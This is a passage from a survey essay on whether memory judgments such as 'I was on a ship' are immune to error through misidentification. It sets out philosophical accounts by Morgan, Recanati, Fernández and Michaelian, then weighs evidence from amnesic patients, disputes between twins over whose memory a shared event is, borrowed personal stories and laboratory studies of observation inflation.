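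You might still be relying on the Commission, since the critic didn't dispute that there was only one gunman. But perhaps you shouldn't trust the Commission about anything if it was wrong about something so basic. Either way, you now also have the critic's word that there was only one. He took this for granted when he used the phrase "the person who shot Kennedy", though he never asserted it. Linguists call this a semantic presupposition. He would have presupposed the same thing if he had denied that the person who shot Kennedy was a CIA agent, or had only asked whether that was so.

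Suppose someone now tells the woman, "You are not the person from whose past your memory derives." She withdraws her judgment that she was on a ship, but she may well still be in a position to know that someone was. That knowledge would rest both on her memory and on what the speaker has just let her know, that the memory derives from some person's past. Her original judgment rested on memory alone, so we can't infer anything about its structure from her new position.

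If someone had told her only that her memory was unreliable, she would again have to withdraw the judgment, but she would have learned nothing about anybody's voyage. Morgan therefore accepts that her judgment presupposes that her memory works. He thinks the test is sound only when the doubt doesn't give the person new grounds for a relevant proposition.

This restriction grew out of an argument about Pryor's view. Smith had tried to show that, on that view, even "I see a barn" would be open to wh-misidentification. If a reliable informant tells you that someone else's seeing a barn is causing your impression of one, you give up "I see a barn" but keep "someone sees a barn". McGlynn replies that you can keep it because the informant has just told you so. He endorses the *original-grounds requirement*, which Smith had considered and rejected. Under this requirement, the original evidence,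 and not merely the challenge, must be able to support the claim that someone is F. Without it, it would not matter what the original evidence was. McGlynn used the requirement to defend Pryor's notion against Smith, and Morgan uses it to defend the immunity of memory judgments.

In one reply that Morgan considers, a defender of the presupposition view might specify that the doubt leaves open whether the memory comes from anyone at all. Morgan answers that one can't simply stipulate this, because "the person from whose past your memory derives" implies that there is one. This answer is insufficient, since the challenger could avoid the phrase and say only "That memory may not come from your past". But a doubt this open leaves the woman with no reason to think that anyone was on a ship, because she may have dreamed it. It undermines her whole judgment, so the case doesn't resemble mistaking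 one person for another.

The defender might accept that result and claim only that the rememberer would have to withdraw her judgment, without claiming that she would still know someone was on a ship. Morgan replies that the error then no longer looks like misidentification, in which a person is right about what happened but wrong about who it happened to.

This is the most convincing part of his case, because the original-grounds requirement also separates the memory judgment from the one about the wife across the street, though both may presuppose an identity. If you learn that the woman you saw isn't your wife, what you saw still gives you reason to believe that some woman is over there. If the woman with the memory learns only that she was never on a ship, her memory gives her no such reason to believe that someone else was. Evans said that believing this would be a shot in the dark.

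### Pryor's package and the miscounted audience

Pryor's account of how memory judgments can involve misidentification doesn't require them to rest on an unspoken identity. He describes the justification that memory provides as a "package deal", in which one part supports the belief that someone did a certain thing and another supports the belief that it was oneself. A judgment is open to wh-misidentification if some possible discovery would undermine the second belief and leave the first intact. He thinks discovering a transplant would do this. As Pryor reads him, Evans objected that Larry can't have thoughts about Earl in particular just by having Earl's memory, and so can't confuse Earl with himself. This objection fails against wh-misidentification, which doesn't require such thoughts.

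In an example from García-Carpintero, your evidence that somebody did something is separate from your evidence about who did it. You cut up some oranges and go out. When you come back, the dish is empty. Several relatives are at home, and any number of them may have eaten some. You then see Mary with orange peel in her hand and conclude that she ate your oranges. You may be wrong about Mary and still know that somebody ate them, because you knew that from the empty dish before you saw her.

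It's hard to find anything in a memory that corresponds to the empty dish. Wright makes a similar point about feeling that one's legs are crossed. He thinks the judgment presupposes an identity, but he still says one can't divide the feeling into a part showing that someone's legs are crossed and a part showing whose they are.

In his earlier paper Morgan tried to turn this contrast into a definition. A judgment "*a* is F" is immune to wh-misidentification if its grounds justify it without offering *independent knowledge* that something is F. The knowledge is independent if the person could have it, on those grounds, even when "*a* is F" is false. Morgan's reasoning was that nobody can gain knowledge by inferring it from a falsehood. If a man knows that there is a skunk in the garden although "that animal is a skunk" is false, he must know it in some other way, in this case by the smell.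 The woman with a transplanted memory has no other way of knowing that someone was on a ship.

McGlynn makes two objections. Suppose the skunky smell comes from burning tires and there is no skunk in the garden. The man still makes the same sort of mistake when he picks out the smallest animal, but he can't know that there is a skunk, because there isn't one. Morgan's definition therefore counts his judgment as immune, which seems wrong. Requiring independent justification instead of knowledge would not fix the definition, because a justified false belief can still justify other beliefs.

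The more serious objection is that people may also be able to get knowledge from a falsehood. In Ted Warfield's example, a speaker counts 67 people in the room when there are really 66. He infers that his 100 handouts will be enough, and he seems to know this even though his premise is false. McGlynn thinks such knowledge is possible, but he mainly objects that Morgan's definition depends on a major controversy in the theory of knowledge.

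McGlynn's own definition requires only that the person's grounds justify believing that something is F, don't justify believing that everything is F, help justify "*a* is F", and don't derive from the fact that *a* is F. Taken literally, this also fits your itch. A feeling that justifies "I am in pain" also justifies "someone is in pain", by a trivial inference, and in this case the feeling doesn't derive from any pain of yours. McGlynn presumably means the grounds for "something is F" to be more general than that. But then his definition also needs some notion of independent support, which is what Morgan was trying to define.

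### Morgan's revised argument

Morgan suggests that the speaker may really be inferring from the true premise that there are *roughly* 67 people, or may simply see that there are fewer than 100. He doesn't expect this to persuade everybody, so he concedes the point for the sake of argument and stops relying on the principle that knowledge can't come from falsehood. He now assumes only that the skunk case is an example of wh-misidentification, and that wh-misidentification has something to do with "something is F" remaining in good standing after "*a* is F" has lost it. Several definitions are compatible with this, and he doesn't think there is a fact about which is correct.

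In the miscount, the same count supports both "fewer than 100" and "67", whereas in the garden smell and sight support separate claims. But if the speaker learns that 67 is wrong, he can still sensibly retreat to "fewer than 100", because people often miscount by two or three and rarely by dozens. So "67" is open to wh-misidentification on some definitions but not on others.

Morgan then gives the same answer he gave about a world where grafts are common. Any detail that makes the memory case more like the miscount can also be added to the itch case. Suppose the woman could easily be wrong about having been on a ship, but only because of a transplant, so that her memory reliably indicates that someone was on one. Suppose she also knows this.

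| Case | Do the grounds divide into parts? | Is "something is F" reliable even if "*a* is F" is false? | Does the person have reason to think so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skunk in the garden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count of 67 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transplanted memory, or itch taken for a pain | No | No | No |
| Either of these, if no other mistake could easily happen | No | Yes | No |
| Either of these, if the person also knows that | No | Yes | Yes |

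Memory and pain come out the same under any definition of wh-misidentification, whichever columns it uses, as long as the memory and pain stories match. Morgan concludes that no definition makes memory vulnerable to this error without making introspection vulnerable too.

Pryor could object to the first column, since on his view a memory does divide into parts. He would then need evidence for the division besides the transplant case, which he wants the division to explain. The last row also counts against memory's immunity more than Morgan allows. The original-grounds requirement excludes what a challenger adds, but not what the person already knew. If the woman has long known that transplants are common and dreams of ships are not, that knowledge may be among her original grounds, and she can sensibly retreat to "someone was on a ship". Her judgment would then be open to misidentification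 in at least one good sense. So would "I am in pain" in the matching story, but an itch carries none of the accurate detail that a transplanted memory does.

Morgan's argument is therefore strongest for memory as people actually have it. McGlynn, who defends wh-misidentification as a real and distinct kind of error, doubts that it helps Shoemaker's side. The following tests survive the dispute, and the original-grounds requirement, which comes first, matters most:

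- Suppose the person learns that it was not she who was F. Set aside whatever else she learned from the correction, keep what she knew before, and ask whether she still has good reason to believe that someone was F. If she does, her judgment is open to misidentification.
- Ask what she would cite if someone challenged her judgment, and count only what she actually relied on. If she would cite a belief of the form "I am that person", as the woman with the passenger list would, the judgment has an identification component.
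- Cast doubt on a single proposition and see whether she would have to withdraw her judgment. This shows that she presupposes the proposition only if the doubt doesn't also give her new reason to believe that someone was F.
- Look for one part of her grounds that supports "someone was F" and another that supports "it was I". If there are such parts, the judgment is open to wh-misidentification. If there are none it may still be open, as the miscount shows.
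- Apply the same test to "I am in pain", with matching details. If that judgment fails as well, the test hasn't found a weakness peculiar to memory.

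## What theories of remembering predict about misidentification

These tests can show that a memory judgment is immune, but not why. Philosophers who offer an explanation start from different views of what a memory is. They disagree most about memories in which people see themselves from the outside.

### What settles whom a memory concerns

The Simple Account, also called the Simple View, holds only that the grounds of an immune judgment don't include an identity. Morgan thinks this is enough of an explanation, and doesn't want to add any claim about the nature of the self or of mental contents.

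Recanati asks why immune judgments don't need an identity premise. He thinks it isn't enough to answer that they come straight from experience, without inference, because "The cat is on the mat" does too, and it is open to misidentification. It doesn't help to call the cat judgment a tacit inference on the grounds that the person can retreat to a weaker claim. Saying that immune judgments involve no inference would then only mean that they leave no weaker claim to retreat to, which is what needed explaining.

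His own explanation extends his account of bodily feeling. He calls the type of experience behind a judgment its mode, and he holds that the mode's function determines whom the experience is about. If a surgeon connected a woman's brain to someone else's legs, she would have an illusion about her own legs. She could learn about the other person's legs only by reasoning about where the signal came from, and she would then no longer be taking the feeling at face value.

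On this view, memory's function is to keep information about episodes that the rememberer went through. Recanati's example is remembering a visit to Rome with Julia. He may have planned the trip and never gone, or gone to Athens, or gone with Mary, but he can't wonder whether somebody else went instead of him. His memory is accurate only if his own past contains such a visit. Similarly, a visual experience isn't accurate just because the scene it presents exists somewhere in Tibet.

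*Thinking of Oneself as Someone* applies a similar idea to animals. A bat that works out its position from its own movements and sensations may get the position wrong, but it can't mistakenly locate another bat instead of itself, because this information can only be about the bat that has it. If that is right, this kind of immunity doesn't require a sophisticated idea of oneself.

Recanati adds that immunity also depends on which concept the judgment uses to pick out the person. If he feels his legs crossed and judges "François Recanati's legs are crossed", his judgment is true but not immune, since he could be wrong about being François Recanati. The type of experience determines that it is about whoever is having it, and only "I" picks out that person in the same way. So when the woman remembers the deck moving under her, her judgment "I was on a ship" is immune, but a judgment that the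 person with her name was on a ship is not.

Recanati's account also ties immunity to the normal working of memory. He dismisses quasi-memory as a fantastic case outside it, though he allows that an abnormal arrangement might become the new normal, as when people get used to lenses that turn the world upside down. Shoemaker's supporters can reply that this is what they mean by de facto immunity, and García-Carpintero (2024), in *Memory-based reference and immunity to error through misidentification*, still defends the view that memory's immunity is de facto. Recanati would have to answer that a state with a different function would no longer be memory.

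Bermúdez (2012), in *Memory judgements and immunity to error through misidentification*, begins with what it takes to have a concept. Perhaps someone has the concept of pain only if she is ready to judge "I am in pain" when she feels pain, so the question of whose pain it is doesn't arise. Bermúdez thinks many immune judgments can be explained this way, but that judgments from autobiographical memory need a different explanation. A plausible reason is that a woman who had lost all her memories could still understand "I was on a ship".

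Bermúdez also wants to explain how people rely on immunity when they reason. Someone who remembers being on a ship and remembers being sick there will conclude that she was seasick, without checking that the same person did both. Larry has Earl's memory of the Sagrada Familia and his own memory of the hospital, so he can't safely combine them like this.

### Fernández's account

On Recanati's account, a memory doesn't have to represent the rememberer, because its type already determines whom it concerns. Fernández (2014), in *Memory and immunity to error through misidentification*, holds that a memory does represent the rememberer. *Observer Memory and Immunity to Error through Misidentification* develops his argument, beginning with perception. When he sees a small cup of coffee in his hand, he is aware of its size through being aware of how much bigger he is. If the coffee spills, he feels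 its heat relative to his own skin. Fernández concludes that perception always represents the perceiver as related to something. He thinks this explains why people see things from a point of view and feel present among them, and why they can duck without first forming a belief about where they are.

He then argues that a memory is accurate only if it matches the past perception it comes from. Suppose he looked at a red flower this morning and misperceived it as white. If he now remembers it as red, he says, his memory is false even though the flower was red. Since the perception included him, an accurate memory of it includes him too. So he can't accurately remember being in front of the flower and be wrong about who was there.

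This argument uses a definition of immunity in terms of accuracy, where the usual one is in terms of knowledge. Fernández calls a memory judgment immune if the following can't all be true together:

1. My memory represents some person as having had a certain property.
2. The memory is fully accurate.
3. I mistakenly think that I am that person.
4. For that reason, my judgment that I had the property is false.

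He aims to establish logical immunity, which requires that no possible case meet all four conditions. His argument depends mostly on the second condition, and critics have concentrated on it.

### Seeing oneself from outside

People sometimes remember a scene from a viewpoint they never had and see themselves in it. Psychologists call this an observer memory, and call a memory from the original viewpoint a field memory. *Visual Perspectives in Episodic Memory and the Sense of Self* gives the example of recalling a family reunion. Asking how you tell which person is you sounds absurd if you recall the reunion through your own eyes, but it makes sense if you recall it from across the room, because you are then one of several people in view.

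People who have an observer memory can usually tell which person in the scene is them, because they already know that the scene comes from their own lives. But a claim of logical immunity covers every possible case, and Fernández grants that someone might suddenly have an observer memory of being on a boat while unsure whether they had ever traveled on one. They would then have to recognize themselves by their looks, as they would in a home movie.

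Fernández tests this with a car accident in a country where the driver sits on the right. He pictures the scene from the seat behind the front passenger, and from there he sees the left side of someone sitting behind the driver. He judges that this person was himself. There are three possibilities:

- He really was sitting behind the driver. Then his judgment is true.
- He was sitting somewhere else, such as in the front. Then his judgment is false, but his memory isn't fully accurate either. It shows the other passenger's left side, so it represents Fernández as sitting to that passenger's left, and he wasn't.
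- He was sitting behind the front passenger, where his viewpoint puts him. Then the image is accurate and the judgment is false. Fernández replies that this isn't an observer memory, because the viewpoint is the one he really had, and that it may not be a memory at all. He argues that a memory must dispose a person to believe that things were as it represents them. This image represents the other passenger as sitting to his right, and he can't be inclined to believe that if he thinks he was that passenger.

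His treatment of the third case is unconvincing, because it disqualifies the image as a memory on the ground that the man makes the mistake in question. A memory might tend to produce a belief but fail to do so when another belief interferes. Evans held that an episode can still seem to have happened after we have concluded that it didn't. The image would also count as a memory on the causal theory, which requires a memory to come from the person's own earlier experience of what it represents.

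In the second case, Fernández assumes that the viewpoint of a memory is part of what the memory represents. He acknowledges that this depends on rejecting "separatism", the view that what an experience is like and what it represents are independent. Another problem is that, by the same reasoning, the memory in the first case represents him as sitting to the left of himself, so every observer memory turns out to be partly false. *Immunity to error through misidentification in observer memories* defends a middle position. It distinguishes several kinds of observer memory and argues that the experienced self is part of what the memory represents in only some of them, with different consequences for immunity.

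### If remembering is a kind of imagining

In 2021, Kourken Michaelian argued against Fernández that observer memories show memory is not immune to error through misidentification. He rejects both Fernández's definition of observer memory and his view of what memories represent. Without that view, the second case becomes a counterexample. Someone did sit behind the driver and look just as Fernández pictures him, so the image can be fully accurate, and Fernández is wrong only in thinking that the person was himself.

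Michaelian's broader theory makes this easier to accept. In *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, Michaelian (2016) defends the simulation theory, which holds that remembering is a kind of imagining. The system that lets people imagine future events, and past events that never took place, also constructs events from their personal past. It draws on information from past experiences, but it needn't use any from the remembered event. If so, there may be no earlier perception that a memory has to match, and Fernández can no longer rely on the second step of his argument. We should also expect a system that constructs scenes to sometimes construct them from a viewpoint the person never had.

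*Reference and Representational Formats in Episodic Memory* (2026) describes a difficulty specific to the simulation theory. If a memory needn't have any causal link to a past event, it's unclear what makes it about that event and not another of the same type. Openshaw and Michaelian, in *Reference in remembering*, try to answer this by appealing to the reliability of the system that produces the memory. The problem bears on misidentification because a memory must be of a definite event for someone to be right about what happened and wrong only about who was involved. If the man has been in two similar accidents, and sat behind the driver in one of them, we need to know which one he is remembering before we can say that he has misidentified himself.

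The simulation theory can also keep some immunity. If the memory system's function is to construct episodes from the person's own past, that function determines whose past is represented, much as on Recanati's account, but not which person in the scene is the rememberer. "I was in that accident" could therefore be immune while "I was the one behind the driver" is not, although both come from the same image. This seems a better account of observer memories than Fernández's, since a person who recognizes herself by her looks can mistake someone else for herself, whether in a mirror or a mental image.

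### Whether the definitions do all the work

James (2021), in *Immunity to error through misidentification and the functionalist, self-reflexive account*, takes a counterexample from the cartoon *Bob's Burgers*. Gayle tells her family that the actress Delta Burke once winked at her in New York. Her sister Linda says that Burke winked at her, not Gayle. James supposes that Gayle saw the wink, is sincere, and is relying on a mental image of it.

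Gayle's image seems to be a memory by Fernández's own standard. He is a functionalist about memory, so he counts an image as a memory because of its role in the person's mind. It must be of a kind that experiencing such an event tends to cause, and it must tend to make the person believe that the event happened and that she experienced it. Gayle's story is right about everything except who received the wink. James thinks such errors are familiar, and psychologists have studied real disputes between siblings over who owns a memory.

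He contrasts Gayle with someone in pain, who can't sensibly ask whose pain it is. Gayle has the impression that the wink was for her, but she could be wrong, and she could sensibly ask whether it was.

James admits that Fernández can avoid the counterexample. In his 2019 book, Fernández says that a memory represents itself as caused by the rememberer's own past perception of the event. A memory of being winked at is then fully accurate only if the rememberer was the one winked at. Gayle's memory isn't fully accurate, so it fails the second condition and her mistake doesn't count as misidentification. James objects that this makes memory immune by definition, just as one could guarantee that people remember only their own experiences by refusing to call anything else remembering. He adds that "I am in pain" stays immune even if the feeling is something else, so its immunity doesn't depend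 on accurate grounds.

Fernández (2021), in *Defending functionalism and self-reference in memory*, answers that the example is ambiguous. If Gayle pictures the wink through her own eyes, her memory is inaccurate, since Burke wasn't looking at her. If she pictures it from outside, with herself in the scene, she has no memory of it. Nobody sees herself from the outside, so such an event doesn't normally cause this kind of image. He thinks Gayle's mind has reconstructed the memory so thoroughly that the memory no longer exists.

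The second half of this answer would also apply to Michaelian's case, but it seems to rule out all observer memories, including the ones that Fernández treated as memories in his paper on the car accident.

Fernández has a better defense of the requirement of full accuracy. Suppose a man falsely remembers standing in front of a tree last week, and by chance someone else did stand in front of it. Fernández says that without the requirement, this case would count against the immunity of memory, though it shows only that memory is fallible. He is right that a definition must exclude such coincidences, but the usual definition in terms of knowledge already does, because the man doesn't know from his false memory that anyone stood there.

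That definition also allows a more natural verdict on Gayle. If she recalls the wink through her own eyes and then learns that it wasn't for her, the image alone gives her little reason to think that anyone else received it. If she instead pictures a woman receiving a wink and takes that woman to be herself, she can still conclude that someone received it after learning that it wasn't for her, so her judgment is open to misidentification.

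### "Jim remembers saying it"

Some evidence about memory comes from grammar. Delfitto, Fiorin and Reboul (2016), in *The semantics of person and de se effects in free indirect discourse*, discuss a pair of sentences from the linguist James Higginbotham:

- Jim remembers saying that John should finish his thesis by July.
- Jim remembers himself saying that John should finish his thesis by July.

If we then add that Jim, thinking it over, isn't sure that he was the one he remembers saying it, the addition sounds contradictory after the first sentence but acceptable after the second. Delfitto and colleagues explain the difference by distinguishing experiences from ordinary events. Several people can take part in one event, but exactly one person undergoes each experience. The first sentence means that Jim remembers an experience of speaking, which leaves no doubt about who was speaking. The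 second can mean that he remembers an event in which somebody spoke, as he might in an observer memory.

The contrast is good evidence that English speakers distinguish between remembering an action from the inside and remembering it as an onlooker would. It also suggests that they treat only remembering from the inside as ruling out a question about who acted. This supports treating field and observer memories differently.

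The grammar of "remember" doesn't show that minds contain a state that can't mislead people about who did something. "Jim knows that it is raining" can't be true if the sky is clear, but Jim can still be wrong about the weather, in which case he only thinks he knows. Perhaps, in the same way, Larry only seems to remember looking up at the windows. Shoemaker asked whether a state like Larry's could give him knowledge of someone's visit, and the grammar leaves that open. James notes that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever build on Higginbotham's examples to argue for the opposite conclusion, that immunity isn't a philosophically interesting phenomenon.

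### What immunity depends on in each account

These theories are mainly about experiences, so applying them to writing takes some extrapolation. Evans did count perception, memory and communication as parts of a single system for handling information, but Recanati leaves testimony aside. Michaelian considers someone who reads in her diary about an event that she couldn't otherwise have recalled. The entry may help her remember it, or she may only be repeating what she read while taking herself to remember, which he calls relearning. He distinguishes the two partly by whether the process that produced the apparent memory was internal to the person.

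Suppose the diary has an entry about a ship, and its reader judges "I was on a ship". The four accounts make the immunity of her judgment depend on different things:

- On the Simple Account, it depends on her grounds. If she would defend the judgment by adding "and I am the person who wrote this", it isn't immune.
- On Bermúdez's account, it can't come just from the concepts in the judgment, so understanding the word "I" in the entry isn't enough. Something about how autobiographical memory supports the judgment has to secure it.
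- On Fernández's account, it depends on what her state represents. Reading the entry would have to give her a state that represents her own past perception of the voyage, including her place in it, and even then he rules out misidentification only where that state is fully accurate.
- On Recanati's account, it depends on the function of the state behind the judgment. Reading the entry would have to put her in a state whose function is to inform her about her own past. She would also have to take that state at face value and think of its subject as "I", without first working out from a name or a description that the writer was herself.

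## Patients and experiments in which memory and ownership come apart

Larry is imaginary, but psychologists have studied real people who disown their own memories or claim someone else's experiences. Larry's case, if it works, shows only that memory lacks logical immunity, so a real case of misidentification would matter more. If healthy people sometimes remember that something happened and are wrong only about who it happened to, then memory lacks even de facto immunity, because the error actually occurs.

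A genuine counterexample has to meet three conditions:

1. Going by memory, the person judges "I was F", and she is wrong.
2. Someone else was F, and her memory derives from that.
3. If she learned that it wasn't her, her memory would still let her know that someone was F, without help from anything she learned in being corrected.

If the third condition fails, she has a false memory of her own life, which is an error of predication. How she came by the memory also matters. A woman who pictures a voyage because her cousin once described it may well know that someone made the voyage, but she knows it from testimony, so her case falls outside the dispute, which is about memory.

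### A man who did not own his past

In 2002 a car hit a 43-year-old engineer on his bicycle, breaking his ribs and pelvis and injuring his head. Klein and Nichols, who call him R.B., report that he lost most of his memories of the days around the accident. He could recall earlier parts of his life at will, but these memories didn't feel like his. He could clearly picture himself as a child with his family on the beach in New London, but he said it was "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation".

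R.B. gave this account about two months after leaving the hospital, when he was no longer taking painkillers. He described a study lounge at MIT in the same way. He could see himself working there with friends and could relive the scene, but he did not "own" it. He did own the fact that he had an MIT degree, and he had no such difficulty with memories formed after the accident. Other people confirmed that the events he described had taken place. He wasn't sad about having to learn to walk again, because it didn't feel as if he was the one who had once been able to walk. Over the following months he came to own his memories one at a time, in no particular order, and after about eight months he owned them all.

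Klein and Nichols conclude that a memory can lack the sense of ownership. They therefore reject the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that nobody can remember an event without being convinced that they existed at the time. They suggest that a brain mechanism normally inserts an "I" into a remembered scene, and that the accident damaged this mechanism for older memories.

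R.B. is not a counterexample to immunity, because he never claimed an experience that was someone else's and so fails the first condition. To be one, he would have had to recall another student's afternoon in the lounge and take it for his own. At most he failed to claim experiences that were his, and he hardly did even that, since he said he had never doubted "intellectually" that these scenes were part of his life. Immunity does not guarantee that everyone who was F will feel entitled to say so.

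R.B.'s case is still relevant because of how he reached the judgments he did make. Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, quotes him as saying that he could infer that the memories were about him from what he knew of their content, and that this took little inference. So when he judged "I studied in that lounge", he seems to have relied on a thought like "the man in this scene must be me". That thought is an identification component, and it left his judgment open to misidentification in a way that a friend's memory of the same afternoon was not. A defender of logical immunity can accept this, since R.B. and his friend had different grounds. But the case does suggest that an accurate image of one's own past isn't enough for immunity.

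### What R.B. was missing

In *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, Roache doubts that R.B. had ordinary memories that lacked only a sense of ownership. R.B. said that recalling the lounge had "the feeling of imagining", and he compared his knowledge of his own past to his knowledge of the Civil War. When he said that the beach scene was "not my memory", he may have meant that it didn't feel like *his* memory or that it didn't feel like a *memory* at all. Roache thinks R.B.'s remarks support only the claim that these scenes did not feel like memories.

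*The Phenomenology of Remembering Is an Epistemic Feeling* divides the feeling of remembering into three typical components: that the event is past, that it belongs to one's own past, and that one's present image results from having experienced it. Klein and Nichols think R.B. had lost the second component, but on Roache's reading he may have lost the third as well, or the whole feeling.

Roache also argues that the case can't show that memory could *always* lack this feeling, since it involves only a few abnormal months in the life of a man with four decades of normal memory. If memories never felt like memories, people would need outside evidence to tell them from imaginings, and memory would no longer give direct knowledge of the past.

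Klein's reply draws on more than twenty pages of interview transcripts. R.B. said that he felt he had lived through the events since his accident, but that recalling earlier ones was like watching a film about himself that he hadn't made. Klein adds that if the older memories were really imaginings, an unprecedented number of imaginings must have turned into memories within a few months. This argument doesn't answer Roache, who agrees that they were memories and says only that they felt like imaginings. The new quotations are better evidence, because they show that R.B. knew the "film" was about him but lacked the feeling of having been there.

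But perhaps the feeling of having been there is much of what makes a memory feel like a memory. If so, the two readings are close. This is consistent with Klein's own theory. In *Making the case that episodic recollection is attributable to operations*, Klein (2013) holds that what people retrieve becomes an episodic memory only when other processes, including one that supplies a sense of ownership, act on it during recall. By that standard, R.B.'s scenes were not quite episodic memories until he felt they were his own.

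The evidence from R.B. depends on one man's descriptions of an experience that is hard to describe, but Klein cites some similar cases. A patient from 1964 could accurately report what came to mind but could not experience it as his own. People with acute depersonalization, a disturbance in which the self seems unreal or remote, find that their memories feel like alien intrusions. All of these people disown something that is theirs. Psychologists turned to twins to find people who make the opposite mistake and claim what belongs to someone else.

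### Two claimants to one experience

The psychologist Mercedes Sheen and her twin each firmly believe that they, and not the other, had a first kiss with a certain boy at summer camp when they were twelve. *Twins dispute memory ownership* (2001) reports three experiments on such disagreements. In *Disputes over memory ownership*, Sheen, Kemp and Rubin later analyzed what people disagree about.

In the first experiment, the researchers interviewed 20 pairs of same-sex adult twins, each pair together, and asked for a memory in response to each of 45 words, such as "bicycle" and "holiday". The interviews produced 36 disputed memories, and in 21 of these cases the twins had not known they disagreed. In the second experiment, according to the later paper, the researchers asked 40 pairs directly whether they had any such disputes, and 26 pairs did. The original abstract mentions only 20 pairs,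 who rated their memories. The twins rated disputed memories as more vivid and emotional than undisputed ones. In the third experiment, the researchers found disputes between other siblings and between friends, though less often.

One pair of 54-year-old identical twins disagreed about which of them had been hurt in a roller-skating accident. Each remembered that a wheel had come off her skate and that she had fallen and hurt herself, while her sister skated home to fetch their mother. They agreed that it happened on the old tennis court and on which friend was with them. Each offered details to support her claim, but both had been there, so the details couldn't settle who had fallen.

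Parents did not reliably know which twin an event had happened to. Sheen asked six parents of twins for ten events each that had happened to only one twin. When Sheen interviewed the twins, they disagreed with each other about who had experienced two of the 60 events. For ten others, they agreed with each other but contradicted their parent.

Sheen and colleagues then sorted 77 disputed memories, 71 of them from twins, by what had happened and whom the person reporting the dispute believed it had happened to:

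| Kind of event | Total | "It was me" | "It was the other" | Uncertain, or claims of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfortune | 34 | 27 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrongdoing or clumsiness | 21 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Success, such as a school prize | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorable present | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Show of courage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Six events count as both misfortune and wrongdoing, so the rows add up to more than 77. People mostly claimed injuries and prizes for themselves and attributed spilled drinks to the other person. In one pair of identical twins, each believed that the other had put Monopoly money in a church collection plate. At least one of them must have forgotten doing it. Immunity doesn't rule out this mistake, which resembles that of Shoemaker's man who fails to recognize his own shout.

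The false claims of "it was me" meet the first condition. Whether they meet the others depends on where the memory came from. The summer camp kiss probably doesn't meet them, because if only one twin was there, the other must have heard about it and imagined the rest. The same goes for two sisters in the third experiment who both remembered having scarlet fever. One of them was at home with a cold, and she can't have retained her sister's fever from the inside, because she never felt it.

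The roller-skating memory is a better candidate for misidentification. If the first twin is wrong, she saw her sister fall, and her memory may well derive from watching the accident. Suppose she pictures a girl falling on a tennis court and takes the girl to be herself. If she learns that it was not her, she can still conclude from the image that someone fell. That would be the kind of misidentification that Michaelian's argument from observer memories would lead us to expect. But she also says she remembers really hurting her elbow and knee. If she now seems to feel the pain and see the ground coming up, these parts of her memory are false, and they give her no reason to think that anyone else fell.

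The twins' behavior doesn't settle this. In the interview, the first twin eventually gave way and said they must have got confused, and neither ever doubted that one of them had fallen. This looks like the retreat to "someone was F" that marks a misidentification. But by then her sister had told her that the fall really happened, and to whom. Under the original-grounds requirement, we have to set the sister's testimony aside, and the researchers had no way of doing so.

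Someone who gives way in a dispute over a memory may still keep the memory. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) describes "non-believed memories", events that people still recollect vividly but no longer believe happened. Contradiction from other people changes the belief more easily than the recollection. Researchers could ask a twin in this position what she recollects, apart from what she now believes, and whether she sees a girl falling or feels herself fall, but nobody seems to have asked disputing twins this.

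### Memories built from what other people said

The neurologist Oliver Sacks remembered a bomb falling near his family's house in London during the Second World War. He could see his father with a pump and his brothers with buckets of water. Roache quotes Sacks's account, in which his brother Michael told him that they had both been away at school at the time. Another brother, David, had described the scene in a vivid letter, and Sacks had evidently pictured it and later mistaken the picture for a memory.

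Sacks's mistake about the bomb is better classed as a false memory built from testimony than as a mistake only about who was there. He was right about the bomb but wrong about having been there, and his image derives from what David saw there. At first he couldn't make sense of Michael's correction, and asked how he could see the bomb so clearly if he had not been there. The image alone gave him no more reason to conclude that David had seen the bomb than that he himself had dreamed it. If he still knew that a bomb had fallen, he knew it from a letter he had forgotten reading.

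This explanation may not fit every disputed memory, because it isn't clear how easily a story turns into a full memory. In well-known experiments, psychologists try to persuade people that they got lost in a shopping mall as children. Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* describes a reanalysis that divided the story suggested in one such study into six core elements, such as crying and being found by an older woman. No participant remembered all six, and those classed as having a full false memory recalled fewer than three on average. Unlike these participants, twins shared a childhood, so they have true memories of the right rooms and people to fill out a story they have heard.

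Brown, Croft Caderao and colleagues (2015), in *Borrowing Personal Memories*, found that most of the undergraduates they surveyed admitted to telling other people's stories as their own or using details from other people's experiences. According to New York Magazine's *Alan Brown, Psychology, great story, do you mind if I steal it?* (2015), 447 students took the online survey, and 53 percent said they had heard someone else tell a story stolen from them. The researchers could not check any of these answers.

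People who borrow a story usually know who did what. Someone who tells a cousin's story as their own to be entertaining, or because that is simpler than explaining whose it was, knows that it is the cousin's. In *Age and Gender Differences in the Borrowing of Personal Stories*, Udry, Becerra and colleagues (2024) treat borrowing as often a form of lying, and expected it to decline with age as lying does. In their survey of people aged 18 to 86, older people reported less borrowing.

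Brown and colleagues also found that a substantial percentage of the students said they were unsure whether some experience had been theirs or someone else's. This bears more directly on immunity, because it is supposed to make no sense for a person going by memory to ask, "It happened to somebody, but was it me?" Some of the students may have repeated a friend's story so often that they could no longer tell whether they were remembering the event or a telling of it. They would then be unsure whether they had a memory of the event at all, and a person who has only a story to go on can sensibly wonder whose experience it was.

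People can also borrow only part of a memory. Brown's university, SMU, describes a study in which Celia Harris and colleagues asked students in Sydney to describe four events from their lives, such as their first day at university. The students then listened to someone else's memories of the same kinds of event. Afterward, 90 percent included at least one of the other person's details in their own accounts. These students remembered their own first day at university but were wrong about some of what happened on it. That is an ordinary error of predication, even though the wrong detail came from another person's life.

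### Remembering an action one only watched

Nobody can go back and check who fell on the tennis court. Laboratory studies avoid this problem because the experimenters know exactly who did what. *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?* describes the first demonstration of an effect called observation inflation, by Isabel Lindner and colleagues in 2010:

1. Participants received simple instructions such as "Shake the bottle". They carried out some of them and only read the others.
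2. They watched another person perform some of the actions they had carried out and some they had not.
3. Two weeks later, in a test they weren't expecting, they had to say which actions they had performed themselves.

Watching an action made people more likely to say, falsely, that they had performed it. Hearsay can't explain this, because the participants saw the action themselves and nobody told them they had done it.

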